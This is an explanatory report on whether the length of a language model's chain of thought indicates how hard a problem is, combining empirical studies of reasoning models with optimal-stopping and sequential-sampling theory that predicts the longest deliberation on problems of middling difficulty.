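# Can the length of a model's chain of thought indicate how hard a task is?

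## What would it take for reasoning length to indicate difficulty?

A large language model is a program that writes text one piece, or token, at a time, predicting each token from all the text before it. OpenAI's rule of thumb is that a token is about four characters of English, or three quarters of a word. A chain of thought is the intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer, and it can greatly affect whether that answer is right. Lee, Che and Peng (2025), in *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, gave the model GPT-4o mathematics questions under various instructions. GPT-4o got 42% right when told to give only the final answer, which took about 10 tokens, and 81% right when told to think step by step, which took 586 tokens on average.

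Reasoning models are language models trained, usually by reinforcement learning (a method that rewards good outputs), to write a long chain of thought, often thousands of tokens, before answering. Users do not always see this chain. OpenAI's programming interface, for example, hides these tokens but bills for them, according to the company's developer guide *Reasoning models*. Reasoning length is the number of tokens in the chain of thought. Some studies also count the final answer, which adds little when the answer is a single number but more when it is a page of code.

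Psychologists and economists have long used people's response times to judge how hard a problem is, much as one might use the number of tokens in a model's chain of thought. In *Speed, Accuracy, and Complexity*, Gonçalves (2024) cites studies of lottery choice, loans and portfolio selection that use response time as an indicator of complexity, along with a large literature in psychology and neuroscience. The reasoning is that a harder problem demands more effort for an equally good choice, and effort takes time. Gonçalves doubts that this always holds, since long thought about a very complex problem may not be worth the time, and derives a model in which expected response time rises with complexity to a single peak and then falls (an inverse-U).

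### A signal that needs no answer key

Reasoning length is available from every run of a model. The more obvious way to measure a problem's difficulty is to have many solvers attempt it and count the right answers, which requires an answer key and many attempts. Unsettled research questions have no answer key, and for some other tasks, checking an answer takes more work than producing it.

People who build tests want a signal of difficulty so they can rank their items. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) treats each benchmark (a standard set of test problems) as a distribution over difficulty, which may have gaps. Finding a gap requires knowing how hard the items are. Schools also need to know how hard their exam questions are. In *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026), ten language models rated questions from ENEM, a Brazilian national exam, from 1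 to 10, for comparison with difficulty scores from a statistical model of exam results.

Operators of models have a financial reason to predict difficulty, because they want to spend computation only where it helps. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model will succeed from its internal activations before it writes anything. They used the predictions to send each question to one of five models or settings. On MATH, a set of competition problems, this matched the best setting's 92% accuracy at about 70% lower cost. However, training the classifiers required graded answers.

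*DyCon* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2026) does not use the grading. It treats the number of tokens left in a chain as the difficulty of the current step, fits a linear predictor of that number on 600 problems, and makes words of second-guessing less likely when the predicted remainder is short. On grade-school problems, one small model then wrote 27.5% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy. The method works as engineering, but it is much weaker as evidence about difficulty, because the predictor's target is itself a length. A close fit shows that the activations carry information about how much text will follow. *DyCon* assumes that more text means a harder problem, which Tu and colleagues describe as a typical assumption in earlier work.

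Evaluators who compare models also want to know whether a model failed because the problem was hard or because the model was weak. To tell, they need to measure problem difficulty and model ability on the same scale.

### What "difficult" can mean

People use "difficulty" to mean at least five different measures. Success rate is the share of attempts that a named solver, or group of solvers, gets right, so a low rate means a hard problem. Puzzle size is a feature of the problem itself, such as the number of digits in a sum or cells in a maze. Steps required is the number of operations a stated procedure needs to reach the answer. Human time is how long people take to solve the problem. The signal-to-noise ratio, from the theory of deliberation, is how much the solver learns about the right answer per unit of time. A low ratio means a hard problem, and an observer has to infer it from behaviour.

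Different measures of difficulty can disagree about which of two tasks is harder. Multiplying two six-digit numbers by the school method takes 36 single-digit products and much carrying, but no insight. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, always succeeds on products up to this size, though it almost always fails beyond twelve digits by twelve. A second task is to decide whether 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two diagonally opposite corners are removed. They cannot, because the missing corners have the same colour and every domino covers one dark square and one light. This argument has only two steps, but someone new to the puzzle may try arrangements for an hour without finding it. The multiplication is therefore far harder when measured by steps required, while the chessboard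 puzzle is probably harder when measured by newcomers' success rate. A comparison of human solving times depends on how one counts the people who give up, and the tasks' sizes can't be compared because digits and squares have no common unit. The multiplication has the higher signal-to-noise ratio, since each finished row brings the answer nearer, whereas each failed covering is only faint evidence that no covering exists.

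Real test items show the same thing to a lesser degree. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) compares difficulty estimated from models' results with the levels that human annotators gave to 500 MATH problems. Median estimated difficulty mostly rises with the annotated level, with exceptions such as the lowest level in geometry. Success rate can also closely track the number of steps required. In *LongReasonArena* (2025), accuracy falls so regularly as the expected number of steps grows that the paper calls required steps an effective proxy for difficulty.

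A claim that reasoning length tracks difficulty is not very informative unless it specifies how difficulty is measured, because the choice of measure can change the shape of the relationship. *Think Smart, Not Hard* (2025) examines models that answer questions about audio recordings. When humans rate the difficulty, the models' reasoning is shortest on questions of medium difficulty. When difficulty is measured for the models instead, length rises steadily with difficulty on the same benchmark.

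Difficulty could itself be defined as a length. Lee and colleagues propose "token complexity", the minimum number of tokens a model needs to solve a given question. In one of their examples, responses longer than about 53 tokens were right and shorter ones were wrong, with two exceptions among 31 instructions. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) similarly defines difficulty as the fewest reasoning steps sufficient for a correct answer. But an evaluator observes the length a model writes, which may be much longer than the length it needs. Finding the point at which the reasoning was sufficient requires an answer key.

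Ability belongs to the solver. It is a general tendency to answer correctly, estimated over many problems. Item response theory, the statistics behind many school examinations, estimates it jointly with difficulty, and *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) applies the theory to language models. In the version used there, the probability that model $i$ answers item $j$ correctly is

$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

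where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ the item's difficulty and $a_j$ its discrimination, that is, how sharply the item separates stronger models from weaker ones. With $a_j = 1$, a model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance, and a model two units above it has 88%. Difficulty in this sense is a refined success rate. Reasoning length does not enter the formula at all, so any link between length and either quantity has to come from evidence.

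### From length back to difficulty

Suppose that one model attempts five problems many times each, with these invented results:

| Problem | Share of attempts correct | Average reasoning length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 2,000 |
| B | 75% | 6,000 |
| C | 50% | 9,000 |
| D | 25% | 6,000 |
| E | 1% | 2,000 |

In the table, each success rate corresponds to a single length, but an evaluator wants to infer the success rate from the length. The table doesn't allow this, because a length of 2,000 tokens fits both problem A, which the model nearly always solves, and problem E, which it almost never solves.

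If average length is a function of difficulty, $L = f(d)$, then length determines difficulty only where $f$ is one-to-one, meaning that no two difficulties share a length. A function that always rises or always falls meets this condition. If $f$ has a peak, problems on opposite sides of it can have the same average length, so the evaluator needs other data to tell which side a problem is on. A few graded attempts at the problem would usually be enough.

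A strong correlation between success rate and length is not enough to show that length indicates difficulty. The correlation is very nearly −1 across problems A, B and C alone, but exactly zero across all five. A benchmark with few hard problems could therefore produce a strong correlation that does not hold for problems without an answer key, where an evaluator most wants to use length to judge difficulty.

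The relationship between length and difficulty may also differ between kinds of problem. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) tests length on a related task, telling right answers from wrong ones, with scores where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Within the MATH-500 benchmark, length scores between 0.838 and 0.929 for eight models. On benchmarks other than the one used for fitting, every model's score drops, by 0.079 to 0.220, and length transfers least well of the signals in the study. A table that matches lengths to difficulties for algebra problems may be of little help with chemistry problems.

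### Three comparisons

Much of the confusion about length comes from running together comparisons that answer different questions.

An evaluator who wants to rank test items has to compare lengths across problems for one model. In such comparisons, longer chains tend to go with harder problems, at least over the range common benchmarks cover. In *HARP*, Yue, Madaan and colleagues (2024) sorted American competition problems into six levels with expert guidance. All ten models they tried wrote longer outputs at the harder levels, including models without special training to reason at length. Human-written solutions were also longer at the harder levels. Yue and colleagues suggest that models may have learned from such text how long to spend on a hard problem. If so, length would partly reflect how people usually write up solutions.

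A within-item comparison, between one model's attempts at the same problem, holds difficulty fixed, so difficulty cannot explain why one attempt is longer than another. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) drew 20 attempts per question from each of several models. They saw the familiar pattern between questions, with low-success questions taking up to 2.9 times as many tokens as high-success ones. But among attempts at the same question, the shorter ones were usually better. For one Nvidia model on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the shortest attempt at each question was right 76.7% of the time and the longest 33.3%.

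The same data show that the length of a single run is weak evidence of difficulty. Those shortest attempts averaged 6,276 tokens and the longest 18,566, a threefold spread on identical questions that is about as wide as the gap between easy questions and hard ones. Short attempts also had little advantage on the hardest science questions in the study, where right and wrong attempts were nearly equal in length. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) likewise finds that accuracy hardly varies with length on easy questions or on the hardest ones. On questions a model solves some of the time, accuracy peaks near or slightly below the average length of the correct attempts.

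Different models can also use very different numbers of tokens on the same problems. In Du, Kang and colleagues' *OckBench* (2025), the small model Qwen3.5-9B averages 116,200 tokens and gets 21.5% right, while the largest model in the same family averages 26,200 and gets 67.5% right. Du and colleagues chose their 200 problems for wide variation in token use, so the gap is larger than a random sample would give. Still, one model using four times as many tokens as another on a problem does not make the problem four times as hard.

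Pooling data from several models mixes these comparisons. *U-Space* (2026) combines three models and finds that wrong answers have longer chains than correct ones on all four of its benchmarks, with median length ratios from 1.33 to 4.79. Some of that gap may arise because hard problems lead to both longer chains and more errors, and some because wordier models make more mistakes. On one benchmark, differences in the models' typical chain lengths produce a second peak in the length distribution.

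The relationship between time and success can even have opposite signs across tasks and within a single task, as Wang (2026) shows in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* with people working on visual puzzles. People spend less time on puzzles they solve more often, but among attempts at the same puzzle, successful ones last roughly a quarter longer. The two tendencies nearly cancel in the raw data, where successes and failures appear to take about equally long.

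Reasoning models write longer chains on problems that take people longer. Wang finds that, among these models, failed attempts at a given visual puzzle also have longer chains than successful ones. But the data contain only one run per model on each puzzle, so, as Wang points out, the estimate compares different models, unlike Hassid and colleagues' comparison. The difference could arise because weaker models write more, even if no model's failures ran longer than its own successes.

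## Why does optimal stopping give the longest deliberation to problems of middling difficulty?

A solver with a reason to save time has to decide when more thought is no longer worth the time it takes. That point comes early on an easy problem because the solver is already nearly certain, and early on a very hard one because more thought would help too little. The mathematics behind this goes back to a wartime question about ammunition.

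### Wald's sequential test

During the Second World War, the US Navy wanted to know which of two projectile designs was better. Coleman recounts in *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* that the standard method was to fix a number of paired firings in advance, say 1,000, and count the wins afterwards. A Navy captain objected that a seasoned officer would often see the answer much sooner. The economist Milton Friedman and his colleague Allen Wallis could not work out how to make use of this, so they described the problem to the statistician Abraham Wald. His solution, published in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945), was a test in which the experimenter decides after every observation whether to accept one hypothesis, accept the other or observe again.

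Suppose that the better design wins 60% of paired firings and that the Navy starts with no idea which design is better. A win for design A is then 1.5 times as likely if A is better as if B is (0.6 against 0.4). Each win for A therefore multiplies the odds that A is better by 1.5, and each win for B divides them by 1.5, so the odds depend only on the size of the lead. If A is eight wins ahead, the odds that it is better are about 26 to 1, a probability of 96%, whether the score is 8–0 or 30–22.

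A tester who stops as soon as either design leads by eight picks the better one 96% of the time, after 37 firings on average. A fixed-length test needs about 76 firings for the same accuracy. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with equal or lower error rates needs fewer observations on average than this kind of rule, whichever hypothesis is true.

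In Wald's test, the error rates the tester will tolerate determine the required lead. If every observation costs money, the tester also has to work out which error rates are worth paying for, and this is an optimal stopping problem.

### A running total of evidence

Gonçalves analyses the continuous version of this problem. A solver must choose between two answers, $a$ and $b$, exactly one of which is right. Evidence builds up over time as a running total

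$$X(t) = \pm\mu t + \sigma B(t)$$

where the sign is plus if $a$ is right and minus if $b$ is right. The first term is the signal, a steady drift of $\mu$ per unit of time towards the right answer. The second is noise of strength $\sigma$. $B(t)$ is Brownian motion, the limit of a random walk with ever smaller and more frequent steps, and at time $t$ it has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $t$. The solver pays a cost $c$ for each unit of time. The signal-to-noise ratio, which is the measure of difficulty here, is $\mu/\sigma$. Since the formulas contain only its square, it helps to write $k = (\mu/\sigma)^2$.

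A solver with probability $p$ on answer $a$ has log-odds of $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Even odds give log-odds of 0, while 1 corresponds to 73% confidence, 2 to 88% and 3 to 95%. For a solver who starts at even odds, Bayes' rule makes the log-odds proportional to the running total:

$$\ell(t) = \frac{2\mu}{\sigma^2}X(t)$$

This comes from dividing the probability density of the observed total if $a$ is right by its density if $b$ is right, then taking the logarithm. When $a$ is right, the total grows by $\mu$ per unit of time on average, so the log-odds grow by $2\mu^2/\sigma^2 = 2k$. The value of $k$ therefore determines how fast the solver's confidence moves towards the right answer.

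### Why the best thresholds do not move

The solver can't recover the time it has already used, so whether it should continue depends only on its current belief and how further evidence might change that belief. In this model, the effect of further evidence depends only on the current belief and $k$. A solver with log-odds of 1 after a minute therefore faces the same choice as one with log-odds of 1 after an hour, so the best rule doesn't depend on elapsed time.

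Further evidence is useful only if it might change the answer. It often will when the two answers seem about equally likely, and almost never will when the solver is nearly certain of one. Thinking longer is therefore worth the effort only while the solver's belief lies between two thresholds, and the solver answers on reaching either one. Gonçalves proves that the best rule has this form in any problem with two answers and two possible states of the world, even when one kind of mistake is worse than the other.

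The argument depends on a constant penalty per unit of time, no deadline and a known $k$. A solver who did not know how hard the problem was would learn something about its difficulty from how much time had passed, and the best thresholds could then change.

### How much confidence is worth buying

In the symmetric case, the two answers are equally likely at the start, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer 0. The edges of the band are then $+L$ and $-L$ in log-odds, so the solver only has to choose $L$.

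Accuracy follows directly from the threshold. When the solver stops, the log-odds in favour of the chosen answer are exactly $L$, so the probability of being right is

$$A = \frac{1}{1+e^{-L}}$$

The mean time takes one more step. Measured in the direction of the right answer, the log-odds end at $+L$ with probability $A$ and at $-L$ with probability $1-A$. Their average net movement is therefore $L(2A-1)$, which equals $L\tanh(L/2)$. Since they move by $2k$ per unit of time on average, the mean time is

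$$T = \frac{L\tanh(L/2)}{2k}$$

In this model, Wald's identity justifies dividing the mean distance by the mean speed, which is not always valid when the stopping time is random.

The best threshold maximises the expected reward minus the expected cost of time, $A - cT$. At the maximum, a slightly higher threshold adds as much to accuracy as it adds to the cost:

$$\frac{1}{4\cosh^2(L/2)} = \frac{c}{2k}\left[\tanh(L/2) + \frac{L}{2\cosh^2(L/2)}\right]$$

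Multiplying both sides by $4k\cosh^2(L/2)$ leaves a short equation:

$$k = c\,(L + \sinh L)$$

where $\sinh L = (e^L - e^{-L})/2$. The right-hand side rises steadily from zero as $L$ rises, so each level of difficulty has exactly one best threshold, and an easier problem always has a higher one. It follows that accuracy also rises as problems become easier.

The equation is a special case of Gonçalves's general solution, but it is much older. In *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006) give an equivalent condition and credit it to a 1965 paper by Ward Edwards. They also cite a 1988 experiment by Busemeyer and Rapoport in which participants chose thresholds close to the best ones. The rule therefore describes at least some human decisions fairly well.

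### Five problems, one price

Let $c = 0.01$, so that the penalty for each unit of time is 1% of the reward for a right answer. The table lists problems from very hard to very easy.

| $k$ (low means hard) | Threshold $L$ | Accuracy | Mean time | Accuracy minus cost of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 6.0 | 0.56 |
| 0.022 | 1 | 0.73 | 10.6 | 0.62 |
| 0.050 | 1.85 | 0.86 | 13.6 | 0.73 |
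| 0.130 | 3 | 0.95 | 10.4 | 0.85 |
| 0.313 | 4 | 0.98 | 6.2 | 0.92 |

A solver can take a mean time of about 6 both on a problem where it does little better than a coin toss and on one it almost always gets right, even though the two problems' signal-to-noise ratios, $\mu/\sigma$, differ by a factor of more than five. Gonçalves proposes telling such problems apart without an answer key by changing the payoffs and observing the choices. The variance of the times does not help, since he finds that it also rises and then falls as difficulty increases.

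Times are also uninformative around the peak, in this case because they change little with difficulty. Between the second row and the fourth, $k$ grows sixfold and accuracy rises from 73% to 95%, yet the mean time stays within about 25% of its maximum. With noisy measurements, all these problems might seem to take about equally long.

The solver in the first row stops at 62% confidence because going much higher would take too long. Reaching 86% on that problem would take 66 units of time on average, and subtracting the time penalty of 0.66 would leave an expected reward of 0.20, less than the 0.50 expected from an immediate blind guess. On the easiest problem, 86% confidence takes only about 2 units. Going on to 98% adds almost 0.12 to the chance of being right and only 0.04 to the time penalty, so the solver should continue.

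### Why the time rises and then falls

As a problem becomes easier, each unit of time yields more information. This makes it worthwhile to seek greater confidence, so the threshold rises, which tends to lengthen deliberation. But the solver also reaches any given threshold sooner, which tends to shorten it. Both effects appear in the formula for mean time, where the numerator, $L\tanh(L/2)$, is the distance that the log-odds must cover, and the denominator, $2k$, is their speed.

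On very hard problems, the first effect is stronger. When $L$ is small, the best threshold is roughly $k/(2c)$ and the distance is roughly $L^2/2$. Doubling $k$ then doubles the threshold and quadruples the distance but only doubles the speed, so the mean time doubles. The time is approximately $k/(16c^2)$, which approaches zero as the signal vanishes. Bogacz and colleagues describe the limiting case, in which the evidence has no drift and the best policy is to guess immediately.

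On very easy problems, speed grows faster than the threshold. Doubling $k$ still doubles the speed, but it adds only about 0.7 to the threshold, because each further step towards certainty removes a smaller remaining chance of error. Deliberation time is then roughly $\ln(2k/c)/(2k)$, which also tends to zero as $k$ grows. Because deliberation time varies continuously with $k$, is positive in the middle and tends to zero at both ends, it must rise and fall at least once. Gonçalves proves that in this model it does so exactly once, with or without symmetric payoffs.

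In Bogacz and colleagues' analysis, the optimal threshold rises and then falls as the drift grows. This is consistent with the account here because they measure the threshold in units of the running total $X$, and a given total is worth more log-odds when the drift is stronger. On an easy problem, the solver can therefore require more confidence while stopping at a smaller total.

Time therefore falls on hard problems only if the solver lowers the required confidence. If $L$ were the same for every problem, the mean time would be a constant divided by $k$, and harder problems would always take longer. Gonçalves emphasizes in the May 2026 revision that the inverse-U appears when the solver sees the difficulty beforehand and adjusts to it.

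### Where the peak lies

Substituting the equation for the best threshold into the formula for mean time gives

$$T = \frac{1}{2c}\cdot\frac{L\tanh(L/2)}{L+\sinh L}$$

The cost of time appears only in the first factor, which scales all times equally. The second factor peaks at $L \approx 1.86$, where accuracy is about 86%. So the solver spends longest on problems it gets right about 86% of the time, whatever the cost of time.

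The cost of time, $c$, affects both the longest mean deliberation time and which problems receive it. The longest mean time is about $0.136/c$, and it occurs at $k \approx 5c$. Halving $c$ therefore doubles the longest mean time and halves the $k$ at which it occurs. Doubling the reward has the same effect, since only the cost relative to the reward matters. Because $cT$ is at most about 0.136, the average cost of thinking never exceeds about 14% of the reward.

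The 86% figure applies to the symmetric problem with two answers and a constant penalty per unit of time. The calculation does not carry over to questions with many possible answers, because a blind guess has a different value there. Even with two answers, the figure depends on the payoffs and on what the solver is trying to maximise.

Suppose that wrongly choosing $a$ is four times as bad as wrongly choosing $b$. Solving Gonçalves's equations for this case puts the peak between 87% and 88%. The difference is larger at the hard end. Once $k$ falls below a certain level, the solver picks the safer answer without thinking at all.

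Gonçalves also considers a solver who pays no fee but values a reward less the longer it takes to arrive. Bogacz and colleagues consider one who wants the most rewards per unit of time over a long run of equally hard problems, with a fixed delay between them. Mean deliberation time has a single peak in both cases, but the peak is at 82% accuracy in Gonçalves's formula and 83% in that of Bogacz and colleagues.

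### Other ways of paying for information

A more general objection is that real deliberation may look nothing like a drifting total. Gonçalves partly answers this with his general model, which has no running total. The solver can use any source of information about the unknown fact, but more informative sources take more effort. A number $\kappa$ multiplies the effort required for every source, so a harder problem is one with a higher $\kappa$. He assumes that the time taken increases with the solver's total effort.

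His Proposition 3 shows that time cannot always rise or always fall with difficulty in this setting. If information arrives almost instantly, the solver gains nearly complete knowledge in close to no time. If it arrives extremely slowly, the solver gathers almost none. That little information is worth almost nothing, and the solver won't spend more time on it than it is worth, so time is again close to zero. Somewhere between these extremes the solver spends more time, so time rises and later falls as difficulty increases.

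The proof leaves open the possibility of several peaks. For a narrower class of costs, Gonçalves gives an exact condition for a single one. Take the symmetric problem with two answers, and let $h(p)$ be the cost of ending with confidence $p$, before multiplication by $\kappa$. The best confidence is the point at which the marginal cost, $\kappa h'(p)$, equals the constant marginal benefit. This makes $\kappa$ proportional to $1/h'(p)$, so the total bill, $\kappa h(p)$, is proportional to

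$$\frac{h(p)}{h'(p)}$$

As the problem becomes easier, $p$ moves from one half towards 1, and deliberation time rises and falls with this ratio. It has a single peak if and only if the ratio does not rise again after it starts to fall.

Two common cost functions meet the condition but put the peak in different places. If cost is proportional to the reduction in entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, the ratio is greatest at about 93% accuracy. If cost is proportional to the square of the distance from even odds, the ratio keeps rising until certainty. In that case, the solver deliberates longest on the hardest problem that it still gets right every time, and easier problems take less time only because certainty has a lower cost.

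| What the solver pays or maximises | Accuracy at the longest mean time |
|---|---|
| Reward minus a constant price of time | 86% |
| The same, with one kind of error four times as costly | 87–88% |
| Reward discounted for delay | 82% |
| Reward per unit of time over many problems | 83% |
| Reward minus a cost proportional to the fall in entropy | 93% |
| Reward minus a cost that grows with the square of the distance from even odds | 100% |

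The existence of a peak is thus much more robust than its position. "Middling difficulty" can include problems that the solver nearly always gets right, so a set of problems with success rates above 90% might lie on either side of the peak or straddle it. A steady rise in time with difficulty over such a set would not be grounds for rejecting the theory, since the decline could begin on harder problems.

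### Right and wrong answers take equally long

The symmetric model also predicts that, over repeated attempts at one problem, right and wrong answers take the same time on average and have identical distributions of times.

The reason is that the thresholds are constant. A solver who stops at $+L$ has log-odds of $L$, whether that happens early or late, so at any given stopping time the right answer is $e^L$ times as likely as the wrong one. With $L = 1.85$, 86% of answers are right, whether they are given after 2 units of time or after 40. *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (2015) calls this property speed-accuracy independence and notes that the simple diffusion model necessarily has it.

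People usually depart from this pattern. The same paper cites reports that quicker answers are more accurate under normal conditions, while slower answers are more accurate when participants have an incentive to be fast. Bogacz and colleagues describe two changes to the simple model that would make errors and correct answers differ in speed. If the drift varies from trial to trial while the threshold stays fixed, errors are slower, because most of them come from trials with weak drift, which last longer. If the starting point varies, errors are faster, because many of them come from trials that began close to the wrong threshold.

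Mixing problems of different difficulty can have a similar effect even when the solver adjusts perfectly to each one. In an equal mix of attempts at the hardest problem in the first table and the one with the longest mean time, errors take 8.0 units on average and right answers 10.4, because most of the errors come from the hardest problem, which the solver gives up on quickly. If the easiest problem replaces the hardest, errors take 12.7 units and right answers 9.6. Whether errors take longer than right answers therefore depends on which problems are in the mix, even though the two take equally long on each problem.

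Comparing attempts at a single problem is therefore a cleaner test of the symmetric model. Hassid and colleagues found that when reasoning models attempted the same question several times, the shorter attempts were usually more accurate. A symmetric model with constant thresholds and a known, fixed signal-to-noise ratio does not produce this pattern.

### Abler solvers can be faster or slower

To study ability, Gonçalves lets the solver choose how hard to work as well as when to stop. More effort strengthens the signal but has a higher cost per unit of time, and an abler solver has a lower cost for the same effort. If a parameter $\lambda$ measures ability, the best effort is constant over time and proportional to $\lambda$. All solvers then incur the same cost per unit of time, but abler ones get more information. In effect, a solver with twice the ability faces the same problem with twice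 the $k$.

A change in ability therefore moves a solver along the same curve as a change in difficulty. It follows, by his Proposition 2, that a more able solver is always more accurate, and that it is faster on sufficiently simple problems but slower on sufficiently complex ones.

Take two solvers who both pay 0.01 per unit of time, one with twice the ability of the other:

| Problem | Solver | Effective $k$ | Accuracy | Mean time |
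|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Less able | 0.01 | 62% | 5.9 |
| Hard | More able | 0.02 | 72% | 10.1 |
| Easy | Less able | 0.15 | 96% | 9.7 |
| Easy | More able | 0.30 | 98% | 6.3 |

On the hard problem, the less able solver soon finds that more thought is not worthwhile, while the more able solver still makes enough progress to continue. On the easy problem, both reach high confidence, but the more able one does so sooner. Gonçalves compares this with students who hand in their exams early, who may have either finished or stopped making progress. He also cites several psychological studies in which faster responses are associated with higher ability on simple tasks and lower ability on complex ones.

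The two solvers also spend longest on different problems, and the more able solver's problem has half the $k$ of the less able solver's. Between those two problems, one solver's time falls with difficulty while the other's rises. Averaging over solvers can therefore blur the peak or, as Gonçalves warns, produce more than one peak, even if each solver's curve has only one.

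## How does the prediction depend on what the solver knows about the problem?

The solver in the model so far knows the signal-to-noise ratio before it starts, so it can decide in advance to spend little time on a very hard problem. Gonçalves acknowledges that this is an implicit assumption, and real solvers often know less. A student may see immediately that an exam question is too hard for her, find out after twenty minutes, or never find out. In the two-answer model, only the first case produces an inverse-U.

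### One threshold for every problem

Suppose that the solver cannot tell hard problems from easy ones and applies a single stopping rule to all of them. In the version of the model that psychologists usually use, the solver answers when the running total $X$ reaches a preset size, $+B$ or $-B$. The mean time is then

$$T = \frac{B}{\mu}\tanh\left(\frac{\mu B}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

which rises steadily as the signal $\mu$ weakens, towards a ceiling of $B^2/\sigma^2$. That is how long noise alone takes to carry the total to a threshold.

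Another rule is to require the same confidence on every problem. This solver needs to know the difficulty to work out how much confidence a given total justifies, but it doesn't use the difficulty to decide how much confidence to require.

The table shows the results of both rules on the five problems from the previous section, with $\sigma = 1$, a time penalty of 0.01 and the thresholds that are best for the middle problem.

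| $k$ (low means hard) | Mean time, difficulty seen at the start | Mean time, fixed total | Accuracy, fixed total | Mean time, fixed confidence of 86% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 6.0 | 16.3 | 70% | 66 |
| 0.022 | 10.6 | 15.4 | 77% | 31 |
| 0.050 | 13.6 | 13.6 | 86% | 13.6 |
| 0.130 | 10.4 | 10.4 | 95% | 5.2 |
| 0.313 | 6.2 | 7.3 | 99% | 2.2 |

The hardest problem takes about as long as the easiest when the solver sees the difficulty at the start, but it takes the longest under either fixed rule. Gonçalves stresses this contrast in his 2026 version.

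The two fixed rules behave quite differently on hard problems. A solver that stops only once it reaches 86% confidence takes nearly five times as long on the hardest problem as on the middle one, and would never finish a problem with no signal. A solver that waits for a fixed total takes only a fifth longer, because noise alone soon pushes the total to the threshold. A curve that levels off on hard problems can therefore come from a solver that doesn't know which problems are hard.

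A solver that ignores difficulty also loses surprisingly little. On the hardest of the five problems, the fixed-total rule earns 0.54 after subtracting the penalty for time, against 0.56 for the best rule, and the gap is smaller on the other four. The loss is serious only on hopeless problems, which give no signal at all. On these, the fixed-total rule loses 0.17 waiting for noise to decide the answer, while the informed solver guesses at once. A solver that rarely meets hopeless problems therefore gains little from learning to recognise them.

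### Learning the difficulty on the way

A solver may also learn how hard the problem is from its own progress. *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices* (Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki, 2018) analyses a person choosing between two items whose values she does not know. Her running total of evidence drifts towards the better item at a speed equal to the difference in value. If she has thought for a long time and the total is still near zero, the difference is probably small. Further thought would then make slow progress, and she would lose little by choosing the wrong item. The total she should require before choosing therefore shrinks with the time $t$ she has spent thinking, eventually in proportion to $1/t$.

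Bhui (2019), in *Testing Optimal Timing in Value-Linked Decision Making*, writes their approximation to the best threshold as

$$b(t) = \frac{1}{2c\,(\sigma_0^{-2} + \alpha^{-2}t)}$$

where $\sigma_0$ is the standard deviation of the values she expects and $\alpha$ is the strength of the noise in what she learns about each item. With $c = 0.05$ and $\sigma_0 = \alpha = 1$, the threshold is $10/(1+t)$. If the true difference in value is $\delta$, the odds that a choice made at time $t$ is right are $e^{\delta b(t)/\alpha^2}$. For $\delta = 1$, choices made after 4 units of time are right 88% of the time, those made after 9 units 73% and those made after 19 units 62%. The problem is the same throughout. Her late choices are worse because she accepts weaker evidence by then.

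Fudenberg and colleagues prove that accuracy on a given problem falls with time exactly when the threshold falls. The optimal threshold does not always fall, so accuracy on a given problem may not fall either. Across all the problems the person meets, however, accuracy does fall with time if her initial expectations are correct. This is because people who stop early have typically received unusually clear evidence, which easy problems supply more often.

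Comparing different people can give the opposite result. Fudenberg and colleagues cite studies in which people who respond faster on the same task are right less often. Their model reproduces this pattern if impulsive people have a much higher cost of time.

Late answers can be less accurate even when thinking time does not follow an inverse-U as difficulty increases. A solver that does not know which problem it faces has to start every problem with the same thresholds. Harder problems have a weaker drift, which takes longer on average to leave a band centred on zero, whether or not the band narrows, although falling thresholds cut off the longest deliberations.

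In this model, a hard choice matters little because the two items are nearly equal in value. On an exam, though, a wrong answer usually loses the same marks however hard the question is. When the stakes are fixed like this, the best threshold still falls, but only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$, according to a 1962 result by Bather that Bhui cites.

Learning about difficulty doesn't always lower the threshold either. *Time-varying decision boundaries* (Malhotra, Leslie and colleagues, 2017) computes the best rule for a solver who wants the most reward per unit of time and faces a mix of two difficulty levels. When some of the problems are very hard, the threshold falls over time, and it falls to zero if the very hard problems carry no information at all. When the mix contains only easy and medium problems, the threshold stays constant or rises.

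The five problems in the table suggest why. The best total to wait for is about 3.6 on the easiest problem, 4.2 on the middle one and 2.5 on the hardest. A solver that expected an easy problem should therefore require more evidence if it gradually finds that the problem is moderately hard, and less if it finds that the problem is nearly hopeless.

The theory also becomes untestable if the cost of time can vary in any way during deliberation. Fudenberg and colleagues show that optimal stopping is then consistent with essentially any choices and response times an observer could see. All the predictions above assume a constant cost of time, or a constant reward available elsewhere.

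### Searching for a solution and giving up

Many tasks do not offer two answers to choose between. Someone looking for a proof or a bug in a program has nothing to submit until they find it. The model below was made for this report to illustrate such tasks, and its numbers are invented. Similar models have been published, and Gonçalves notes that decision time can also rise and fall in some models where decisive evidence arrives at random moments.

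The solver assigns probability $q$ to the problem being solvable by the methods it has. If the problem is solvable, a solution arrives at rate $r$, so the chance of finding it in the next short interval $dt$ is $r\,dt$, however long the search has already lasted. The solver gains 1 for a solution and nothing for quitting, and loses $c$ per unit of time. A harder problem has a lower $r$. The solver knows $r$ but not whether the problem is solvable.

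A solvable problem is still unsolved after time $t$ with probability $e^{-rt}$, while an unsolvable one is certain to be. By Bayes' rule, the updated chance of solvability is

$$q_t = \frac{q e^{-rt}}{q e^{-rt} + 1 - q}$$

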